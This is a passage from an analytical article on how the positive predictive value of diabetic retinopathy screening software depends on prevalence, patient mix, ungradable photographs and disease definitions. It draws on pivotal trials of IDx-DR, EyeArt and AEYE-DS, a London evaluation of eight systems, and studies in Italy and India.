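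The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 87.2% and 90.7% whatever the prevalence, but the trial's results give reason to doubt this. For example, specificity was higher in people over 65, and half of the 26 participants with drusen or wasting of the pigment layer beneath the retina tested positive. A clinic with a different mix of patients could have a PPV above or below the calculated one, so these figures are more suitable as planning estimates than as predictions of a particular clinic's PPV.

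Abràmoff and colleagues argue that false positives do limited harm because an eye care provider examines everyone the system refers, so a false positive does not raise the risk of unnecessary treatment. The FDA accepted a version of this argument. It reasoned that American guidelines already recommend a yearly examination by an eye care professional, so a false positive sends people to an appointment they were due to have, though it might lead to "alarm fatigue".

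The FDA's reasoning seems right about the individual patient's safety, and it helps explain why the agency could authorise a device with a false-positive rate of about 10%. It is weaker as an argument about services, because at 5% prevalence the eye clinic would see two people without mtmDR for every one with it. It also applies less well in a country like England, where photographic screening is itself the recommended yearly check and a referral is an extra appointment.

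### The correction for enrichment

Enrichment can change specificity as well as prevalence. People with very high blood sugar who do not have mtmDR may still have more microaneurysms than other people without it, and so be easier to mistake for cases. Abràmoff and colleagues planned a correction for this before the trial. They fitted a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the 621 people without mtmDR, with enrichment as the explanatory variable, and used it to estimate specificity for someone recruited in the ordinary way. The corrected specificity was 90.7%, compared with the observed 89.5%.

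The size of the correction can be used to estimate specificity in each group. The model used Firth's small-sample adjustment, which in a case this simple amounts to adding half a correct result and half an incorrect one to each group. With that adjustment, the published 90.7% corresponds to 366 correct results among the 403 people recruited normally. That leaves 190 correct among the 218 recruited through enrichment, a specificity of about 87%. The false-positive rate was therefore roughly 9% in people recruited normally and 13% in those recruited through enrichment.

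The trial did not correct sensitivity for enrichment. The stated reason is that enrichment was meant to bring in more severe cases. The FDA's summary describes the 87.2% sensitivity as "corrected for enrichment", but the paper states that the sensitivity model had no explanatory variables, and the Firth adjustment alone turns 173 of 198 into 87.2%.

That explains the design, but the sensitivity may not apply to ordinary patients. The system caught every case at level 43 and above, which shows that severe disease is easier to detect. If the enriched cases were more severe, sensitivity among ordinary recruits could have been below 87%. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of HbA1c on sensitivity, which is somewhat reassuring, but with about 100 cases in each recruitment group, they could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

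According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested a later version of the software on the records of 850 participants from the 2017 trial, so that version's sensitivity of 87.7% comes from the same enriched sample.

### Later pivotal trials

EyeArt's trial ran from April 2017 to May 2018 and also used enrichment. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection*, published in 2021, covers 893 patients and scores each eye separately. It reports 95.5% sensitivity and 85.0% specificity for mtmDR, with specificity rising to 87.8% after correction for enrichment. The US National Institutes of Health and non-government sources supported the research.

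Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt, analysed 655 of the participants for the FDA and separated those who joined during an initial period of sequential enrolment from those who joined later, when sites could favour patients at high risk based on HbA1c, duration of diabetes and, in type 2 diabetes, dependence on insulin. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary, mtmDR prevalence in primary care rose from 12.2% of eyes in the sequential period to 15.5% in the later one. PPV fell from 64.7% to 54.4% because specificity fell from 92.0% to 85.6%. Had specificity stayed at 92%, the higher prevalence would have raised PPV to about 68%.

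This one comparison supports only weak conclusions, because the sequential primary care group had only 45 people and 11 diseased eyes, and the 95% interval for its PPV runs from 40% to 86%. The groups also differed unexpectedly: the sequential patients had a higher average HbA1c (9.2% against 7.8%), while far more of the later group had type 1 diabetes. At the ophthalmology sites, PPV did rise with prevalence, from 46% to 58%.

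EyeArt's separate result for sight-threatening DR shows the effect of low prevalence more clearly, because it comes from the same eyes as the mtmDR result. In the later primary care group, 4.2% of eyes had sight-threatening disease. Specificity was 92.2%, higher than for mtmDR, but only 22 of 69 positive results were correct, a PPV of 32%.

Disease was less prevalent in the three AEYE-DS studies than in the IDx-DR trial. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) attributes the 60% PPV in the first study, AEYE-1, to a "natural prevalence" of 12.3%. AEYE-2 photographed 317 of the same participants with a handheld camera, and AEYE-3 used that camera on a new group. The FDA summary of the two handheld studies confirms that they were not enriched and that prevalence was about 12%. AEYE Health, the system's maker, submitted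 the studies to the FDA and is the first affiliation listed on the paper.

AEYE-1 also compared one photograph per eye with two. The percentages in Innolitics' copy of the clearance summary imply that the system found 54 of 57 cases with two photographs and 53 with one, but that the second photograph added 11 false positives. With two photographs, PPV fell from 60% to 54%, and specificity was below its preset goal. The published results are for one photograph per eye.

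Dvey-Aharon and colleagues compare AEYE-DS's specificity of 91.4% with 89.5% for IDx-DR. The IDx-DR figure was observed in a partly enriched sample, and the corrected figure of 90.7% reduces the advantage to 0.7 percentage points. Comparing PPVs would wrongly favor IDx-DR. AEYE-DS had the lower PPV, 60% against 73%, despite better sensitivity and specificity, because disease was half as common in its study.

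The highest prevalence was in the 2024 trial of LumineticsGo, a version of the IDx-DR software adapted to a handheld camera. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, funded the trial. Of the 567 participants analysed, 38.9% had mtmDR; the 29.0% prevalence in the abstract is the share of eyes. Abràmoff and colleagues do not say whether they enriched recruitment. They describe the sample as representative and the prevalence as comparable to the 20–25% in other recent primary care studies, which is hard to reconcile with 38.9%. The participants' average HbA1c was 10.0%, higher than even the 9.4% in the partly enriched 2017 trial, so this was clearly a high-risk group, however it was recruited.

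The last column below recalculates each PPV at 5% prevalence, again holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. For IDx-DR it uses the published model figures.

| Trial | Enriched? | Prevalence of mtmDR | Specificity | PPV in the trial | PPV at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Partly | 24.2% | 89.5% (90.7% corrected) | 73% | 33% |
| EyeArt, primary care, sequential (eyes) | No | 12.2% | 92.0% | 65% | 40% |
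| EyeArt, primary care, later period (eyes) | Partly | 15.5% | 85.6% | 54% | 25% |
| LumineticsGo, handheld | Not stated | 38.9% | 82.2% | 71% | 19% |
| AEYE-1 | No | 12.3% | 91.4% | 60% | 36% |
| AEYE-2, handheld | No | About 12% | 94% | 68% | 45% |
| AEYE-3, handheld | No | About 12% | 89% | 53% | 31% |

Every trial reported a PPV above 50%, but at a prevalence of 5% all of these PPVs fall below 50%. LumineticsGo's reported PPV is the second highest, but its PPV is the lowest when all the systems are compared at the same prevalence. Almost four in ten people in its trial had mtmDR, which raised the reported PPV despite a false-positive rate of nearly 18%. AEYE-2 and AEYE-3 had nearly the same prevalence, so they show the effect of specificity. False-positive rates of about 6% and 11% gave PPVs of 68% and 53%, although each trial had so few cases that chance could account for the gap.

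The specificity in the EyeArt rows is probably higher than it would be if Eyenuk had counted patients instead of eyes, because a false positive in either eye is enough to refer a person without disease. In the LumineticsGo trial, specificity was 88.4% when the researchers counted eyes and 82.2% when they counted people.

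## Why specificity changes with the patients screened

Recalculating a trial's PPV at 5% prevalence, as in the table above, assumes that the system would wrongly flag the same share of disease-free people in a new clinic as it did in the trial. That share depends on who the disease-free people are. Some have normal retinas, while others have drusen, a few microaneurysms, or cataracts that blur the photograph. A system may flag 4% of one group and 40% of another. Its specificity is an average across these groups, weighted by how many people from each attend.

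This variation is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. The higher false-positive rate among patients recruited through enrichment in the IDx-DR trial was a small example. Sensitivity is also an average, over mild and severe cases. Two clinics with the same software and prevalence can therefore have different PPVs.

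### Eight systems on the same London visits

Most studies test one system on one group of patients, so it is hard to tell whether differences in their results come from the software or the patients. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on the same photographs. They used about 1.2 million images from every consecutive visit to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The software ran on a secure server without access to the human grades, and no company had trained its system on these images. The NHS and two charities paid for the work.

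The researchers invited 25 companies, and 17 did not take part, including the makers of IDx-DR and iPredict. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have feared poor results, so the eight that did take part could be better than average.

The analysis covers 201,438 visits by 126,365 people, whose average age was about 60. South Asian patients made 39% of the visits, White patients 32% and Black patients 17%. The reference standard was the programme's final human grade for the worse eye, and referable disease meant R2, R3 or M1, as it does in England. The graders found referable disease at 24,479 visits, or 12.5% of those they could grade. This is far above the 2.8% that the English programme referred in 2015–16. Counting visits instead of people may be part of the reason, since people under closer surveillance have their eyes photographed more often.

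The next table gives the results for gradable visits. The likelihood ratios follow from the sensitivities and false-positive rates.

| System | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV | NPV | Likelihood ratio, positive | Likelihood ratio, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 16.9% | 99.4% | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 26.1% | 99.6% | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 18.5% | 98.5% | 1.6 | 0.11 |
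| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 33.5% | 98.1% | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 22.1% | 96.8% | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 39.4% | 97.8% | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 47.0% | 97.5% | 6.2 | 0.18 |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 97.0% | 3.4 | 0.22 |

No system reached a PPV of 50%, even though one gradable visit in eight was referable. The NPVs are more informative than in Midland, because calling every visit clear would have given an NPV of only 87.5% here. A negative result cut the odds of referable disease to about a thirtieth of their pre-test value with EyeArt, and to a little under a quarter with DRISTi.

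Some of the spread in specificity reflects where each company set its operating threshold. NEC caught nearly all referable disease but also flagged 70% of the visits without it. Thresholds cannot explain all of the spread, however, because DRISTi had both lower sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate than OphtAI.

These false-positive rates are much higher than the 6% to 18% in the American trials, but they measure something different. A positive result in London meant that the system had detected some sign of DR, could not assess the photographs or had failed technically. Rudnicka and colleagues compared that result with referable DR, so correctly detecting mild DR counted as a false positive. This probably partly explains why EyeArt's specificity was 60% in London and 85% in its own trial, which tested its output for mtmDR. Six of the eight systems also had a second threshold aimed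 at more severe disease.

A positive result also had milder consequences than it would in autonomous use, because Rudnicka and colleagues evaluated the software for triage, where a human grader looks at every positive. In England, everyone in whom a first-level human grader sees any DR already gets a second look, as do a tenth of those in whom the grader sees none. A person with mild DR whom the software flagged would therefore get much the same second look as they do today.

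### Mild disease and the false-positive rate

Rudnicka and colleagues also report that all eight systems flagged at least 95% of visits with R2 or R3 disease, but differed much more on milder grades. The last column below is a recalculation that assumes 10% of the people without referable disease have mild DR, compared with 23% in London.

| System | Flagged: no DR | Flagged: mild DR, no maculopathy | Flagged: mild DR with maculopathy | False-positive rate in London | False-positive rate if 10% have mild DR |
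|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 61.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 69.5% | 64.9% |
| EyeArt | 26.4% | 84.5% | 97.8% | 39.8% | 32.2% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 50.6% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 60.1% | 54.7% |
| OphtAI | 13.2% | 66.3% | 87.3% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
| DRISTi | 38.9% | 60.8% | 83.7% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| Remidio | 8.6% | 54.3% | 83.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% |
| MONA | 4.3% | 44.1% | 79.9% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Retmarker | 18.2% | 46.1% | 79.5% | 24.6% | 21.0% |

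MONA's overall false-positive rate is a weighted average of its rates for visits with no DR and visits with mild DR. MONA flagged 4.3% of the 131,669 visits with no DR (about 5,660) and 44.1% of the 39,668 visits with mild DR and no maculopathy (about 17,490). Together these make roughly 23,150 false positives among 171,337 visits, or 13.5%. About three-quarters of the false positives were therefore in people whose diabetic retinopathy was too mild to refer.

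In general, if a share *m* of the people without referable disease have mild DR:

false-positive rate = *m* × (rate in mild DR) + (1 − *m*) × (rate in no DR)

If *m* were 10%, MONA's rate would be 0.10 × 44.1% + 0.90 × 4.3%, or about 8.3%. If *m* were 40%, the same software at the same threshold would have a rate of about 20%.

This matters when someone uses London's figures to calculate another clinic's PPV. If 5% of the people attending that clinic have referable disease, MONA's sensitivity and 13.5% false-positive rate in London give a PPV of 25%. But if only 10% of the people without referable disease there have mild DR, the false-positive rate is 8.3% and the PPV is 35%. Midland is a more extreme case, because only eight of its 191 people without referable disease had mild DR. With that mix, MONA's false-positive rate would be about 6%. At Midland's prevalence, this would give a PPV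 of 13%, compared with 6% using London's false-positive rate.

The mix of patients can change which system has the lower false-positive rate. Retmarker's rate was slightly lower than OphtAI's in London. With 10% mild DR, the order reverses, because OphtAI flags fewer people with no DR and more people with mild DR than Retmarker does. DRISTi's rate hardly changes because it flagged many people in both groups.

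Sensitivity depends on the mix of cases in the same way. About 76% of London's referable visits had mild DR with maculopathy, the grade the systems detected least reliably. MONA detected 80% of those and 98% of the R2 and R3 visits. If the two groups were equally common, its overall sensitivity would be about 89% instead of 84%.

Results from a diabetes clinic in Lodi, northern Italy, provide a rough check on these calculations. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) tested DAIRET, an Italian version of Retmarker, on 1,051 patients without known DR. It flagged 18.6% of those graded as having no DR and 53.1% of those with mild DR, fairly close to Retmarker's 18.2% and 46.1% in London. Weighting the London rates by the mix of grades in Lodi gives a predicted false-positive rate of 22.5%. The actual rate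 was 24.0%, with an interval of about 21% to 27%.

That is encouraging, but London's unadjusted 24.6% would have been an equally good prediction, because Lodi's share of mild DR was not very different. The two studies also defined referable disease differently. Lodi's definition was moderate or worse DR on the international scale, and its ophthalmologist did not grade the macula. Prevalence did differ. It was 2.4% in Lodi, where the PPV was 9.2%, compared with 32.7% for Retmarker in London. Retmarker's London sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given a PPV of about 8% at Lodi's prevalence. The mix of grades is worth correcting for, but a large difference in prevalence will usually matter more.

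### One set of positives, three definitions

Because so many false positives have some retinopathy, changing the threshold for disease changes the PPV a great deal. MONA flagged about 43,770 gradable visits in London, and the table below shows those results under three definitions of disease.

| What counts as disease | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any DR | 33% | 59% | 96% | 87% |
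| English referable DR | 12.5% | 84% | 86.5% | 47% |
| R2 or R3 only | 3% | 98% | 80% | 13% |

A company and a critic could truthfully report PPVs of 87% and 13% for the same positives by defining disease differently. The American mtmDR definition would probably give a PPV between 47% and 87%, because it also counts the more serious R1 cases as disease. Rudnicka and colleagues do not subdivide R1, so the exact figure is unknown.

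A broader definition of disease raises PPV but lowers sensitivity. Under the broadest definition, MONA misses four in ten people with disease, nearly all of them with mild DR. In Lodi, DAIRET flagged 271 people, of whom 40.6% had any DR and 9.2% had referable DR. It detected 59.5% of people with any DR and all 25 with referable DR. Quoting the PPV for any DR beside the sensitivity for referable DR would make the system look good on both measures, but the two figures use different definitions of disease.

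### Age and ethnic group

The false-positive rate in London also varied with who the patient was. These rates cover everyone without referable DR, including people with mild DR.

| System | Under 30 | 30–44 | 75 and over | White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 83.5% | 66.3% | 77.5% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 44.6% | 32.4% | 56.2% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 47.6% | 53.2% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
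| OphtAI | 24.2% | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 27.2% | 25.4% | 66.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Remidio | 20.4% | 13.5% | 28.3% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 14.4% | 11.4% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Retmarker | 35.4% | 17.3% | 40.4% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

Every system wrongly flagged people aged 75 and over more often than people aged 30 to 44, and all but EyeCheckup AI also wrongly flagged people under 30 more often. Differences in the proportion of people with mild DR cannot fully explain this, because even among visits with no DR, the differences between subgroups reached 44 percentage points for one system.

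MONA's sensitivity for referable DR was also lower in older people, at 76% in those aged 75 and over compared with 90% in those under 30. Rudnicka and colleagues think the likely cause is poorer photographs due to cataracts and small pupils. Human graders also did worse with older people. In records from two London programmes, first-level graders marked 99% of visits with active proliferative disease as referable in the youngest group and 92% in the oldest.

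The direction of the ethnic difference varies by system. DRISTi wrongly flagged a larger share of White patients than Black patients, EyeArt and MONA did the reverse, and NEC and OphtAI had nearly equal rates in the two groups. Each group had tens of thousands of visits, so chance is not a plausible explanation for gaps of this size. But the rates are not adjusted for age or for the share with mild DR, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the appearance of the retina itself. If 12.5% of each group had referable disease, MONA's PPV would be about 54% in White patients and 42% in Black patients.

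Rudnicka and colleagues describe the systems' performance as equitable across population subgroups. This is fair for sensitivity for R2 and R3 disease, which typically varied by less than two percentage points within a system, but less so for false-positive rates. They chose a sample of 200,000 visits to estimate sensitivity for proliferative disease about equally precisely in the three main ethnic groups. This emphasis on sensitivity is reasonable for triage, because an unnecessary look by a human grader does much less harm than a missed case of proliferative disease. A service using one of these systems autonomously would have more reason to worry about the subgroup differences in false-positive rates.

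In the LumineticsGo trial, Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant differences in sensitivity or specificity by race, ethnicity or sex. Only about 350 participants did not have mtmDR, so the trial could easily have missed a specificity gap as large as MONA's six points.

### Drusen, sheen and other look-alikes

Photographs of people with no DR can show other things that resemble it. In Midland these were mostly drusen, sheen and a dirty lens. Vassallo and colleagues reviewed the ophthalmologist's reports on the 161 people in Lodi whom DAIRET had flagged and who had no DR. Image artefacts accounted for 22 of them and natural light reflexes for 17. Another 13 had a thin membrane on the surface of the retina, and eight had drusen or related changes. The ophthalmologist recorded no alternative finding for half of the 161, so why the software flagged them is unknown.

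High blood pressure can also lead to false positives, because it can cause haemorrhages and exudates without diabetes. Martin, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular biomarkers*, ran three systems on photographs from a hypertension clinic in Perth, Western Australia. At least one system reported DR in 29 people who had neither diabetes nor raised blood sugar. Retinal specialists found signs of hypertensive damage in 21 of them, mostly narrowed arteries. Five had a blocked retinal vein, and several had drusen or macular degeneration.

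DR Grader, which appears to be the Midland system, flagged 24 of the 29. RetCAD, which is also designed to detect macular degeneration, flagged 13, and Eyetelligence, which covers glaucoma as well, flagged eight. It seems plausible that a system trained to recognise other diseases is less likely to mistake them for DR, but three systems are too few to establish this. The patients came from a specialist clinic for hard-to-control blood pressure, so these look-alikes would be less common in ordinary screening.

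Sheen is more common in young people, and human graders can mistake it for exudates too. In Lodi, the people with false positives caused by reflexes had a median age of 33. DAIRET's specificity for referable DR was 70% in people under 65 and 82% in those 65 and over. It was only 50% in the 77 people with type 1 diabetes, who were mostly younger.

This is the opposite of Retmarker's pattern in London, where the false-positive rate rose from 18% in patients aged 45–59 to 40% in those aged 75 and over. The software was closely related, but the London programme widened patients' pupils with drops and Lodi's clinic did not. London also counted as positive any photograph that the software could not assess. Either difference might help explain the contrast. A clinic should not assume that another clinic's age pattern will apply to its own patients.

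In *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Tan-Torres, Praveen and colleagues (2025) tested whether sheen causes false positives. They used a Google system on 321 people aged 18 to 45, nearly all with type 1 diabetes, at a diabetes clinic in New Delhi. They expected more errors in the younger patients but found fewer. Per-eye specificity for moderate or worse DR was 97.9% at ages 18 to 25 and 92.1% at ages 26 to 45. They suggest that the human graders also mistook sheen for exudates, so some of the software's false positives were counted as true positives.

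The mix of grades offers a simpler explanation. Among eyes without moderate or worse DR, 8% in the younger group had mild DR, compared with 25% in the older group. A system that flagged 30% of eyes with mild DR and none of the eyes without DR would have had specificities of about 97.6% and 92.4%, almost exactly what the study found. The result therefore does not show that sheen is harmless, because comparing two age groups without separating the grades can hide whatever effect sheen has.

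### Specificity and prevalence across medical tests

Populations with little referable disease often have little mild disease too. Where this holds, specificity should tend to rise as prevalence falls. Researchers have found this pattern outside eye screening.

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain this change with a simulation in which a disease is defined by a cut-off on a continuous quantity, such as blood glucose, and the test measures that quantity with some error. The error only matters for people near the cut-off. If the whole population becomes healthier, a smaller share of the people without the disease are just below the cut-off, so specificity rises. A larger share of the remaining cases are just above it, so sensitivity falls. Both measures varied by about 30% over the range of prevalences simulated. DR fits this model fairly well, since its grades divide a continuous scale of damage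 and mild DR lies just below the cut-off for referral.

Real studies also show lower specificity where the disease is more common. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that a test correctly cleared a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high, and the odds that it detected the disease in a person who had it were 1.47 times as high. A test with 92% specificity and 85% sensitivity in the low-prevalence studies would therefore have about 84% specificity and 89% sensitivity in the high-prevalence ones.

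This is an average association, so it is a poor basis for correcting any one figure. The studies within a meta-analysis also differed in their thresholds and reference standards, which can affect prevalence and accuracy at the same time. An earlier analysis cited by Usher-Smith and colleagues found a significant association in only about a third of 23 meta-analyses.

If the average pattern holds for AI screening, the PPVs calculated at 5% prevalence in the previous section are somewhat too low, because the systems would wrongly flag a smaller share of people without the disease where it is less common. In EyeArt's trial, specificity in primary care was also higher in the period with lower prevalence.

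The error can also go the other way. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in a practice where 10% of patients with coughs and colds have one. A study that compared hospital patients who had infections with orthopaedic patients who did not reported 97% for both sensitivity and specificity, which implies a PPV of 78%. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which implies a PPV of 50%. The hospital study had left out the doubtful cases, which are mostly what a family doctor sees. A collection of retinal photographs that included only clear-cut disease and healthy retinas would overstate an AI system's accuracy in the same way.

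Published specificities for DR software vary so much that any single figure is doubtful. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis of prospective studies published up to early 2023, found a pooled specificity of 92% per patient and no difference between groups of countries or grading scales. But *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a systematic review, lists individual studies with specificities from 20% to 100%. IDx-DR had a specificity of 90.7% in its pivotal trial but 68.5% in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, which compared it with RetCAD.

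Patient mix is only one possible reason for differences in specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, a 2026 study in which one experienced nurse took all the photographs, reports a specificity of 99.8% for MONA, compared with 86.5% in London. MONA flagged 4.3% of the London visits with no DR, so removing every person with mild DR from the London data would raise its specificity only to 95.7%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the camera, the threshold, the way each study handled poor photographs, or other conditions that resemble DR in patients without it.

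## Unreadable images and imperfect reference diagnoses

Screening services usually refer people whose photographs are ungradable, but many studies exclude them when calculating PPV, so the published figure covers only some of the patients who reach the eye clinic. PPV also depends on the reference standard, and experts reading the same photograph often disagree.

### Ungradable photographs

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 5% of whom have referable disease, using software with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity. The software cannot grade the photographs of 100 people, and disease is as common among these 100 as among the rest.

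| Group referred | People | With referable disease | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 109 | 41 | 37% |
| Ungradable | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Everyone referred | 209 | 46 | 22% |

A study that left out patients with ungradable images would report a PPV of 37%. That is a fair measure of the software's performance on gradable photographs, but an eye clinic planning its appointments should expect only 22% of all referred patients to have referable disease. Referring patients with ungradable images lowers that percentage whenever disease is less common among them than among patients with a positive AI result.

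The share of photographs that are ungradable depends heavily on whether the clinic uses drops to widen the pupils. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy*, which covers digital retinal photography, found an average of 17.8% without drops and 6.1% with them. The share also depends on who reads the photographs. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a study of an urban telemedicine programme, it ranged from 3% to 27% between readers.

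Most people with ungradable photographs do not seem to have sight-threatening disease. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, followed up 799 people with ungradable photographs who had a full eye examination within a year. Of these, 0.6% had severe DR, 2.6% had proliferative DR and 2.9% had DME, although another 24% had background retinopathy of unrecorded severity. In Scotland, Looker and colleagues followed 3,567 people with ungradable first photographs to their next screening. About 62% had no DR, 10% had some, and 28% were ungradable again. People with ungradable photographs were 72 years old on average, so many may have had cataracts or small pupils.

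Studies differ in how they handle patients with unreadable images. The IDx-DR trial left them out of its main analysis, while the London evaluation counted them as positive. In Lodi, neither the software nor the ophthalmologist had an "ungradable" category, and Vassallo and colleagues report that the software mostly flagged the poorer images as suspected DR. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, also used software that graded every image, but it excluded patients if a human grader could not read either eye.

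Counting ungradable photographs as positive lowers specificity for human graders as well as software. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, two doctors who counted them this way had specificities for any DR of 70% and 76% without pupil-dilating drops, and 89% and 92% with them.

Papers often don't make clear which method they used. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) cites a survey which found that only a third of diagnostic studies adequately reported how often inconclusive results occurred and how researchers handled them.

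Even a single paper can treat ungradable eyes in two ways. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Lim, Regillo and colleagues (2022) compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists on 999 eyes from EyeArt's pivotal trial. They report counting the 26 ungradable eyes as positive, but their data show that they did this only when calculating specificity for each of the two groups of clinics (86.3% and 88.0%). They left those eyes out of the overall specificity of 88.4%, which is why it is higher than both group figures when it should fall between them. Counting ungradable eyes as positive throughout would lower the overall specificity to 86.7% and the PPV from 68% to 66%. The difference is small because so few eyes were ungradable. Eleven of the 26 had mtmDR, about twice the proportion among the gradable eyes, so patients with ungradable eyes are not always at low risk.

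The choice matters much more when photographs are poor. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) tested Zeiss's VISUHEALTH-AI DR in a house-to-house survey across 20 regions of India. Field workers took the photographs with a handheld camera and without pupil-dilating drops. Human graders found 3.8% of the 20,489 eyes referable and 16.0% ungradable. The ungradable share ranged from 1.5% to 38.8% by site. The published percentages imply that the software labelled about 1,635 eyes referable and 3,650 ungradable. The software's instructions recommend hospital referral for both groups.

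| Eyes counted as positive | What counts as correct | Correct / positive | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "referable" only | Referable DR | 484 / 1,635 | 30% |
| AI "referable" or "ungradable" | Referable DR | 484 to 772 / 5,280 | 9% to 15% |
| AI "referable" or "ungradable" | Referable DR, or ungradable to the human graders | 2,920 / 5,280 | 55% |

The middle row is a range because the paper does not give the number of eyes with referable DR that the software called ungradable. Nunez do Rio and colleagues regard their results as a worst case, because the human graders could use several photographs of each eye while the software was given only those centred on the macula. Even so, the same output has a PPV of 55% if referrals of eyes that people could not grade also count as correct, and at most 15% if only referrals of eyes with referable DR count.

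### ARDA in southern India

In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked the results of Google's automated retinal disease assessment (ARDA), which had by then screened more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The team included staff of Google, its sister company Verily and Aravind Eye Hospitals, which uses ARDA. They drew random samples of photographs about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, at 45 sites that included local vision centres, diabetes clinics and large hospitals. Three US ophthalmologists graded each photograph and tried to settle any disagreements. The analysis covers 4,537 patients, with one photograph each.

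| Target | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative DR | 3.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 50.7% | 99.9% |
| Sight-threatening DR | 10.1% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 67.9% | 99.5% |

ARDA was slightly less specific for sight-threatening DR than for severe or proliferative DR, but its PPV was higher because sight-threatening DR was nearly three times as common. At the 3.7% prevalence of severe or proliferative DR, ARDA's sensitivity and specificity for sight-threatening DR would give a PPV of about 42%. Brant and colleagues point out that a positive result for severe or proliferative DR still raised the probability of disease 14-fold, to 50.7%. Many of the patients with false positive results probably had moderate DR, which the service refers anyway.

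These figures describe only gradable photographs. ARDA could not grade 947 of the 4,537 for DR (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%). ARDA found 32.5% of photographs ungradable in patients over 60, compared with 14.9% in younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the quality check is deliberately strict so that the grading algorithm receives better photographs. A strict check can raise the published specificity and PPV by excluding difficult photographs from the calculation, but it can also send more people to the eye clinic.

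Excluding ungradable images can also remove cases of disease from the analysis. Brant and colleagues report that ARDA graded four patients with severe or proliferative DR as having only moderate disease. Four misses and a sensitivity of 97.0% imply a denominator of about 134 cases, but the ophthalmologists found 146. The other dozen or so apparently had photographs that ARDA could not grade. The service refers such patients, so their exclusion did not put them at risk. All 146 met the criteria for referral, which is why the paper claims a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%.

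The service referred anyone with at least one eye that ARDA graded as having moderate or worse DR or DME, or that it could not grade. The published counts give a minimum number of referrals in the sample:

947 ungradable + 417 moderate + 123 severe + 134 proliferative = 1,621

At least 1,621 of the 4,537 patients (36%) were referred. This is a minimum because the referral rule also covers people with DME and milder DR. The ophthalmologists confirmed sight-threatening DR in 398 patients. Even if all 398 were referred, they would make up at most 24.6% of referrals, compared with the published PPV of 67.9%.

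This is a rough estimate of the yield. The study used one photograph per patient, while the service decides on both eyes. The service would therefore refer some people because of an eye outside the sample, and some of those eyes would have disease. The referral rule is also meant to catch moderate DR. The ophthalmologists found moderate or worse DR in 557 patients, equal to about 34% of 1,621, before counting anyone with DME and milder retinopathy. They also could not read 596 photographs, so some patients without confirmed disease may have had it.

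Another weakness of the accuracy figures is that Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists agreed. The excluded photographs were probably harder to grade than average, perhaps on the border between two grades, and ARDA may well have made more mistakes on them. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that dropping patients with borderline test results can inflate accuracy estimates in a similar way.

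### Choosing a reference standard

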